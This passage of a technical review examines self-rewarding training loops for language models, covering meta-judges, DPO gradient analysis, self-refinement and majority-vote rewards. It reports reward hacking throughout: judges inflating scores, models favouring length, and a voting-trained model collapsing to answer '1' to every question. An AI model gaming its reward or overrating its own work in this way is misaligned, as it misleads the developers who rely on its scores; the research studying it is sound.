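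The two loops also used different length settings. The loop with judge training used a ρ of about 0.3 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth, while the simpler loop used no band until the fourth round, when ρ was 0.1. Raising that last value to 0.3 brought the simpler loop only to 35.8 per cent, so the fourth-round setting alone does not explain the difference. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the loop with judge training finished at 29.1 per cent and the simpler loop at 27.3, each with a margin of about 2 points.

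The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds because the meta-judge had become biased. It chose the grading with the higher score 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent of the time after one round of training. It also developed a strong tendency to pick the first grading when both gave the same score.

A meta-judge of this kind teaches the judge to give high scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested this by having successive judges grade answers from the same original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. According to the paper, the higher scores made it harder for the judge to tell good answers from better ones.

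DPO needs only the order of the answers, so a judge that gives high scores can still be useful. The trained judge began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which separated good answers more finely, although the instructions did not allow them. But if most answers score close to 5, small random differences between gradings determine which answer the model learns from.

### Why the training signal fades

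The DPO loss shows what happens when preferred and rejected answers become hard to tell apart. The loss, given in full in the first section, has the form $-\log \sigma(m)$, where *m*, the expression inside σ, is the margin of the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. The reference model does not change during the round, so differentiating with respect to the weights θ gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

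The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$ scales the update. At the start of a round, the model and its reference are identical, so $m$ is zero and the factor is one half for every pair, however informative the pair is. The expression in square brackets moves the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. If the two answers affect the weights in nearly the same way, the two terms nearly cancel.

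Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the model's internal representations of the two answers. Then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|,$$

where *C* depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero, provided that *C* stays bounded. The proof treats text as a continuous quantity that maps one-to-one onto its representation, so it is better read as an idealised argument than as a theorem about real models.

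Similar answers can still make a useful pair. Two solutions to the divisor question might match until the last line, where one gives 24 and the other 18. The matching tokens cancel exactly, so the update concentrates on the line where the answers differ. The model learns little from a pair whose answers differ only in ways unrelated to quality.

A poor judge can weaken the signal even when the answers are very different. Suppose it picks the better answer of a pair with probability *p*. At the start of a round, the average update is then

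$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(2p - 1)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{better}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)\big].$$

A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time keeps 60 per cent of the signal, and one that is right 55 per cent of the time keeps only 10 per cent. At 50 per cent the updates average zero, but each is still as large and points in a random direction. Under plain gradient descent, a loop with near-identical answers would stall, while one with a random judge would wander and could get worse. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, makes these cases less different because it scales up small gradients, including their noise.

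Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score Llama 3.1 8B's preferred and rejected answers from each round on the same 5-point scale. The difference between the scores shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds, and the representations of the two sets of answers became more alike. Because an outside model did the scoring, inflated self-grading cannot fully explain the smaller difference. But GPT-4o-mini cannot score an answer above the top of the scale, so the true difference in quality may have shrunk less.

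The loop did not collapse, although a literal reading of the theory predicts that it would. Its length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 13.3 per cent after the first round, then 17.0, 17.5 and 19.9. Even a much weaker signal can apparently support some improvement, at least by this measure.

### Pairing answers from different versions of the model

To keep the preferred and rejected answers from becoming too similar, Wang and colleagues also use answers from the initial model and a temporary "future" model. The current and initial models each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The highest-scoring of the current model's seven becomes the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. The researchers train the future model on these pairs with DPO, and it writes seven more answers. If the best of these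 scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces it. They then discard the future model and train the current one on the resulting pairs.

Each round therefore requires two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary rounds. They also tested a version that used only the past answers, and a loop that fine-tunes the model on its highest-scoring answer without any rejected ones.

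| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled win rate (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Past answers only | 8.7 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Past and future answers | 8.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | – | – |

One table in the paper gives the bottom row's first round as 24.1 instead of 20.5. Whichever is right, the past answers account for most of the final advantage over ordinary self-rewarding. The model in the top row, trained only on the answers it rated highest, degraded and finished below its starting point. Yuan and colleagues had also found that training on good answers alone did not help.

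The remedy may also train the model to write longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the initial model's answers averaged 1,324 characters, while the new model's averaged 1,820 after one round. Pairing a recent answer with an old one will therefore often pair a long answer with a short one, and DPO can train the model to favour length as easily as quality. Several runs fit this explanation. In the second round with Mistral 7B, the raw win rate rose from 32.1 to 35.2 per cent while the length-controlled rate fell from 32.1 to 30.6. With a 3B Llama model, the raw rate rose from 5.7 to 8.2 and the length-controlled rate fell from 4.8 to 3.4.

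Model size strongly affected both methods. At 3 billion parameters, four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate only from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent, and the remedy also ended at 3.4. At 70 billion, ordinary self-rewarding raised the win rate from 20.0 to 35.6 per cent and the remedy reached 38.7, so the remedy's advantage was much smaller than at 8 billion.

Tests with known answers give the remedy some independent support. The 8B model started at 53.0 per cent on GSM8K and reached 55.0 with ordinary self-rewarding and 56.3 with the remedy. On the programming test HumanEval, the corresponding scores were 22.0, 23.8 and 26.2, though the gap between the last two is about four problems. Unlike the original 70B loop, neither version appears to have become worse at other tasks as its chat answers improved.

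### A drop in the third round

A model that has been through DPO contains a second judge, which needs no grading prompt. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of its reference gives an "implicit reward" for any answer. Chen and colleagues built a loop called DICE on this reward, with a penalty for length:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|.$$

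Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the latest model, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the one before it, and |*y*| is the answer's length. The researchers chose α so that preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. In the Zephyr experiment, this reduced the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21. They also mixed in pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference data used in the model's original DPO training, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from that data.

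Both DICE and a loop with a prompted judge deteriorated in the third round.

| Length-controlled win rate (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

DICE lost about 7 points on each model, most of what it had gained. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop. The four-round loops that kept improving used new prompts each round, which fits this suspicion, but they also differed from DICE in many other ways.

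Another of their experiments shows that such a drop can happen without a failing judge. They trained Zephyr for two more rounds on the fixed UltraFeedback pairs, without having the model judge any answers. Its win rate rose to 13.4 per cent and then fell to 5.0. Llama 3 8B did not decline under the same procedure, so the risk of overtraining seems to depend heavily on the model.

The implicit reward has a further weakness. Without the length penalty and the old data, inserting it into the KL-penalised solution from the first section gives

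$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}.$$

Apart from normalisation, each round multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor as the round before. After the first round, the judge adds no new information and only pushes the model further in the same direction. Real DPO training follows this formula loosely at best, but the formula suggests why a few rounds might help and more might overshoot.

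*CREAM* (2024) addresses unreliable labels with a regulariser based on how consistently the model ranks answers from one round to the next. If successive versions disagree about which answer is better, the label is probably unreliable, and the model should learn less from it. The table gives average accuracy for a Llama 3 model on five benchmarks: GSM8K and four sets of multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations. Round 1 is supervised fine-tuning.

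| Average accuracy (per cent) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Implicit reward with consistency regulariser | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

The regularised loop was the only one of the three still improving in the last round, and it improved on all five benchmarks. Two rounds of DPO are too few to show that it avoids a later decline. Consistency is also a limited test of quality, because a model can make the same mistake every time. This kind of regulariser can remove random errors from the labels but not a stable preference for, say, longer answers.

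### Score inflation without any training

An author model and a judge model can drift away from human opinion even if no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a model edited college application essays and another copy judged them. The judge gave written feedback and scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. The author model then revised the essay, and the two repeated this five times.

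The researchers started from 23 essays written by people and ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also varied whether each role could see one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the essays with the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence.

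With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones. People thought the essays had become worse by the final round, but the judge's scores stayed high. Grammar was the only part of the rubric where the human and judge scores kept rising together. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose too, so the two diverged less.

One GPT-3.5 sequence shows how unreliable the scores could be. The judge's five item scores for the original essay averaged 5.8. The average rose to 7.6 after a first edit and 8.6 after a second, which mainly added adjectives and a closing passage about leadership. The third edit left the text unchanged, but the average fell to 8.0 and the score for detail dropped from 9 to 7.

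When Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge these essays reasonably well, which points to the history of edits and advice as the cause of the inflation. The inflation was clearest when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the difference between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each combination, this does not show that the difference had disappeared.

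Giving the judge a clean context is an easy precaution, and most loops that train a model already include it. Yuan and colleagues give the judge one prompt and one answer at a time. Inflation in those loops must come from changes in the weights or from answers that suit the judge's existing biases.

Earlier in 2024, Xu and colleagues' *Perils of Self-Feedback* had reported a growing "self-bias", in which the model's scores for its own work rose as refinement continued. According to Pan and colleagues, that study mostly compared the scores with automatic measures based on reference answers, and only one experiment used a human rater. The human ratings of the essays are therefore the stronger evidence that models inflate their own scores.

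Refinement has also had limited success on reasoning. Pan and colleagues cite several studies on this point, including one by Huang, Chen and colleagues whose title states the finding: *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A little arithmetic shows why the task is hard. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. When it reviews its work, it fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

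$$(1-a)f - as.$$

A model that starts at 80 per cent accuracy and corrects a fifth of its wrong answers improves only if it changes fewer than one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones. This limit gets stricter as the model's starting accuracy rises.

Refinement has worked better in programming and mathematics, but several of the successful methods let the model run code or use other tools, which gives it an outside check on its answers. Training on revisions may also help, as it did slightly in Qi and colleagues' Knights and Knaves experiments.

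### Telling an exploited judge from an undiscerning one

An exploited judge still separates answers clearly, but by something other than quality, such as length or a grand closing paragraph, so its scores need a correction for that bias. An undiscerning judge gives nearly all answers the same score or ranks them at random, and the remedy is a finer scale, more gradings per answer or more varied answers. A rising average score doesn't show which problem a judge has, because the rise could come from better answers, answers that exploit the judge or, as with the meta-judge, a judge that has become more lenient.

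A better test uses the answer pairs the loop trains on. Developers can compare the gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected answers with the gap in ratings from people or a separate, trusted judge.

| Difference in the judge's scores | Difference in outside ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, in the same direction | The judge is working |
| Large | Near zero or reversed | The judge rewards something other than quality |
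| Small | Small | The answers are too similar, or the judge cannot separate them |

For the last row, the outside raters can pick the best and worst from all the answers to each prompt. If they find a large difference between the two, the judge is missing it. If they do not, the model's answers have become too alike, and the generation-verification gap would be small under any judge. Developers can also have each round's judge score the same stored answers to see whether a bias existed from the start or grew during training.

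The self-rewarding experiments cover only parts of this test. Wang and colleagues used an outside measure of the difference between preferred and rejected answers, but did not measure the difference among all the answers. Chen and colleagues found that DICE's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same data. They made that comparison in the first round, so it cannot explain the drop in the third.

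Freezing the judge would stop its standards from drifting, but the model could still learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Wang and colleagues used AutoJ-13B, a separate judge with fixed weights, instead of the model's own verdicts. In the second round of their past-and-future method, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3 to 35.4 per cent, while the length-controlled rate, which adjusts for answer length, fell from 26.6 to 19.9 per cent.

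## Rewarding agreement and confidence

A loop can reward answers that the model gives often or assigns a high probability, without having the model grade them. These rewards need no answer key, and early in training they can raise accuracy about as much as true labels do. In long runs on large problem sets, accuracy then usually falls, sometimes to near zero.

### The majority-vote algorithm

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a voting loop much like that of Zuo and colleagues. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer to the question and 0 otherwise. They took a new vote from the current model before every update. Their main runs used 16 questions per step and 32 answers per question.

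The update uses RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. In the divisor example, the wrong answer, 18, wins the vote with 15 of 32 solutions. Each solution ending in 18 scores 1 − 14/31, or 0.55, and each one ending in the right answer, 24, scores 0 − 15/31, or −0.48. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The method depends on right answers being more common than any single wrong answer on most questions.

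### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, which is a score computed from the model alone. A fully sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives the response with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the original model assigns to the whole response. Training on it adds no information, but it can make good responses easier to produce, provided that the original model tends to give them higher probabilities. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely response overall. In tests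 on six tasks and seven models, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding.

Developers can sharpen a model by fine-tuning it on the likeliest of several samples, or by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With the log-probability as the reward, the KL-penalised solution from the first section becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

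If β is 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results, so the ratio between two responses with probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent rises from 2:1 to 4:1. As β shrinks, the model approaches certainty. The fine-tuning method also needs coverage, meaning the original model must give good responses enough probability to appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can work with less coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses.

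Voting and log-probability can select different answers. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of producing one particular solution that ends in 18, and a 1 per cent chance of producing each of forty differently worded solutions that end in 24. The response with the highest log-probability ends in 18, but 24 wins the vote by 40 per cent to 10.

### What voting does to one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect of the voting reward on a single question. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. In the KL-penalised solution, responses with that answer have their probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and all others keep theirs until the rescaling. The new probability is

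$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is right. The table follows a question where a wrong answer has a narrow lead and the factor is 2.

| Probability (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
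| Leading answer (wrong) | 40 | 57 | 73 | 84 |
| Right answer | 35 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| All other answers | 25 | 18 | 11 | 7 |

If the most common answer had been the right one, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 40 to 84 per cent. Over a whole set of questions, accuracy under this formula approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer was right at the start. A model whose most common answer is right on 60 per cent of questions should therefore level off at 60 per cent accuracy. The formula accounts for this saturation, but not for a drop to zero.

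The calculation assumes that the vote always identifies the model's most probable answer, but with few samples it often doesn't. If the model in the table wrote only eight answers, the default number used by He and colleagues, the right answer would beat the most probable one in about 36 per cent of first votes. A few early wins could then reverse the outcome.

### Whether the model must become certain

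He and colleagues state a theorem that *p* converges to 1, so the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer. In the main text, the theorem rests on two assumptions, that the majority answer never changes and that *p* rises at every step. These assumptions do not guarantee that *p* converges to 1. For example, *p* could go from 40 to 50, 55, 57.5 per cent and so on, with each rise half the previous one, and never pass 60 per cent. None of these steps is larger than the odds formula allows with a factor of 2.

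The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. A real update covers only part of the distance from *p* to the target *p′*, and the proof assumes that this fraction never falls below some minimum η greater than zero. Write α for $e^{1/\beta}$ and $p_0$ for the starting probability. Each step then multiplies the probability of all the other answers, 1 − *p*, by at most

$$1 - \eta\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}.$$

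This number is below 1 and the same at every step, so *p* does converge to 1. The printed proof instead uses a bound whose inequality is reversed, but substituting the starting probability fixes it.

The result also depends on the KL penalty's reference model. The proof resets the reference to the current model at every step. With a fixed reference, the leading answer in the table would stop at 57 per cent however long training lasted. In practice, a fixed reference may constrain the model very little. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

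He and colleagues also tested the convergence directly by training on four MATH problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers' share of the samples rose from 7 to 15 per cent at the start to 98.5 to 99.8 per cent after 50 steps, and none of them lost its lead. The theory therefore describes the training well for a single problem with plenty of samples.

### The same answer to every question

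Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a competition mathematics site. They tested the model on other competition problems. With the MATH and AIME sets, voting worked about as well as true labels. On DAPO, voting kept pace with true labels at first and roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true labels continued to improve. The peak was three-quarters of that run's final score.

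When accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to any prompt with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. A model that answered every question correctly would earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward correct answers if a constant answer is easier to learn.

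The calculation for a single question cannot explain this collapse. The theorem assumes that each question's majority answer never changes, but 1 cannot have been the initial majority answer to most of these problems, so the majorities must have changed. This likely happened because the model uses the same weights to answer every question. Once it is rewarded for answering 1 on some questions, the updates make that answer more likely on others too.

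Repeated data did not cause the collapse either. At 16 questions per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the set. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model with twice as many parameters, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

Three remedies helped. Early stopping, using true labels for only 1 per cent of the DAPO problems (about 170), found a point close to the peak on every test. Taking the votes once from the original model and keeping them fixed made training stable, with similar accuracy, because answering 1 to everything no longer earns a high reward. The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by true pass rate or by the size of the majority. The model did not collapse in three passes and did about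 as well as one trained with true labels on the full set. Its answers soon agreed about 90 per cent of the time, so there was little reward left to gain, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still end in collapse.

Another approach makes agreement harder to fake. As He and colleagues describe it, Co-Reward, a method from 2025, also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question. A response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original wording and one for matching the majority answer to the new wording. If the divisor question produced a majority for 18 in one wording and 24 in the other, both answers would earn one point, so the reward would favor neither. The method assumes that mistakes depend on wording, so it doesn't protect against errors that survive rephrasing, and a model that answers 1 to every question still earns full marks.

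### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues compared voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also training on DAPO. They tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
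| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High probability of the whole response | Very short answers |

The last two kinds of failure result from how the rewards are calculated. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response only 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

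Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but favors repetitive text. Ten tokens with probabilities of 0.5 have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model adds ninety repeated tokens with probabilities of 0.99, the average rises to −0.08, although the extra text adds no information. Voting avoids both problems because it counts only final answers.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per question. Almost every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They take this to mean that the decline is probably a fundamental limit and not an engineering problem. The decline occurred across different rewards, which supports their view, but they tuned only one small model on one training set. Fixed labels also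 stabilised the loop of Shafayat and colleagues, which suggests that part of the problem is letting the labels change with the model.

### Strengthening the first preference

To see how confidence rewards affect individual problems, He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH500 and trained a fresh copy of the 1.7B model on each for 100 epochs. The reward was the average log-probability per token, so this experiment does not test voting. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer under greedy decoding changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

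The exceptions arose from differences between the greedy answer and the highest-reward sample. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample kept switching between right and wrong.

Training on one problem could also change the answer to another. The researchers took six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and again trained on each one alone. The answers to two problems outside this set went from wrong to right. The same two had improved in the first experiment, so the researchers already knew that a little sharpening could correct them. The result shows that training on a wrong answer can correct answers to other problems, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

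### Small training sets

The voting loop was less stable with larger training sets. He et al. ran it for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but began to hack the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed, while those with 512 always did.

He et al. suggest that small sets cause local overfitting without changing the model's general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a modest difference given that only the second run collapsed. Shafayat et al. offer a simpler explanation. On a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a question every time. All the rewards for that question are then equal, so training effectively stops. A large set keeps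 supplying questions that the model still answers inconsistently.

Under either explanation, voting is better suited to test-time training, in which developers adapt a model to the specific questions they want answered. When He and colleagues trained on 40 problems from the AMC competition, accuracy rose and stayed up, and scores on AIME 2024 also improved. Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse with the 30 AIME 2024 problems, but the gain over taking a vote among the original model's answers was limited.

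Training on a small set of problems can raise scores even when nearly all the votes are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40 per cent of the vote. After the first 100 steps, no vote during training was right, yet scores on two other competition benchmarks rose. This does not establish that wrong votes carry useful information about mathematics, because Qwen models have also improved with rewards unrelated to correctness, and some early gains from confidence rewards come from learning the required output format. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help separate these explanations.

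### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute such gains to the fact that each update adds up the gradients from many questions. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

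Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that true labels would give, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one that votes give on the same answers. Wilson and colleagues write

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\,G_{\text{true}} + E,$$

where *E* is at right angles to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number *s* changes only the size of the useful part of the step, while *E* changes the direction. For *B* vectors of equal length, the length of their sum is

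$$\text{length of each} \times \sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)},$$

where ρ is their average pairwise cosine, a measure of how far they point the same way. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had a ρ of about 0.022 on questions with a right majority. With unit vectors and a batch of 256, they would add up to a length of about 41. Now suppose a quarter of the votes are wrong and the 64 errors are also unit vectors. If their directions are unrelated, they add up to 8. If they all point the same way, they add up to 64 and overwhelm the useful signal.

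The measured errors were nearly unrelated. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected voting update pointed in the same direction as the expected true update, with an estimated cosine of 1 within the margin of error. To test whether the unrelated errors explained this, the researchers corrupted true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they chose the same share according to response length. When they flipped 31 per cent by length, the update pointed away from the true one.

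Confidence rewards did slightly worse than votes by this measure. Intuitor, which uses self-certainty, had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length. A confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every question, so its errors add up. This is consistent with the failures in which the model learned to be brief or repetitive.

Shared updates can also take a model past the limit in the single-question calculation. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes for 20 steps and tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling the original model would have.

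These results do not contradict the later collapse, because they cover only the start of training. Twenty steps of 256 questions come to 5,120, fewer than the 7B model of Shafayat and colleagues had seen at its peak, although the models and batch sizes differ. The voting run was already showing signs of trouble, as its entropy rose sharply after step 15 and the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84 per cent at step 8 to 75 per cent at step 20. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. According to the account, shared errors such as a habit of answering 1 to everything will not cancel.

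Votes were also less effective than true labels, even over 20 steps. On MATH-500, training with votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer out of 64 from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training with true labels raised it to 84.5 per cent. Voting mainly improved single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points with true labels.

Wilson and colleagues disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels. Wilson's group found that fixed votes, taken from the original model, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the true update as the model changed. If fixed votes mainly make each useful step smaller, a run of several hundred steps could still catch up, which would reconcile the results. Nobody has compared fresh and fixed votes on the same model over both a short and a long run.

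### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* contains a theorem that appears more hopeful. It uses the log-probability reward and says that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. A poor start here means that the original model $\pi_0$ has little confidence even in its likeliest response, $y^*(x)$. The theorem measures this by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

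which is 2 if the likeliest response always has a probability of one half, and 100 if it always has a probability of 1 per cent. After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, consider the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem bounds this share by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0}\Big), \qquad\text{where}\quad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

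Here *c* is the lowest probability that any model in the loop assigns to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. Because *q* is below 1, the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is the basis for the claim about a poor start.

The theorem concerns how confident a model is, not whether its answers are correct. A model that answered "1" to every prompt with complete certainty would satisfy it perfectly, so the guarantee is compatible with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. The theorem also assumes that the class of models being trained contains the exact solution to each round's problem.

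More rounds also help less than they appear to, because rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. The definition of *c* includes the original model, so the permanent first term, 1/√*c*, is always at least as large as √κ₀. If the original model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 per cent on every prompt, √κ₀ is 10 and 1/√*c* is at least 10. The expression in brackets is then at least 20 after one round and at least 10 after any number of rounds.

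κ₀ becomes enormous for long answers. If every token of the most likely response has a probability of 0.9, κ₀ is about 38,000 for a 100-token response and more than 10²² for a 500-token one. No realistic number of samples makes the bound useful for a page of reasoning.

### Differences between models and subjects

How long a voting loop lasts depends heavily on the model. In another test by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed by step 200, while a fine-tuned model of the same size and family remained stable. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels.

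He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose which model to train, a test that would use less than a fifth as many tokens. The test as defined needs an answer key, although they say it needs no true labels, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match those from the key. Seven models is also a small sample for establishing a general rule.

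Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They trained the models with very few examples, with corrupted labels, and with rewards the models generated themselves. For each run, they recorded the first step at which the training reward reached 99 per cent of its maximum. The table shows results for training on eight problems with true labels. Gains in mathematics are measured on MATH-500, and gains in science on a set of hard physics, chemistry and biology problems.

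| Model and subject | Steps until reward levelled off | Gain by that step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 268 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 161 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, science | 61 | 1.8 |

Llama reached its maximum reward fastest and gained least. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models whose reward rises slowly are learning methods that transfer, while those whose reward rises quickly are memorising answers. The results for the two Qwen models on mathematics do not fit this pattern exactly, and neither do the results on the graph puzzles. On the graph puzzles, an 8B Llama model levelled off after 29 steps and a 7B Qwen model after 150, but Llama gained more on one of the two test puzzles (10.1 points, against 8.3 for Qwen).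 On the other, Qwen gained 19.8 points and Llama 1.8.

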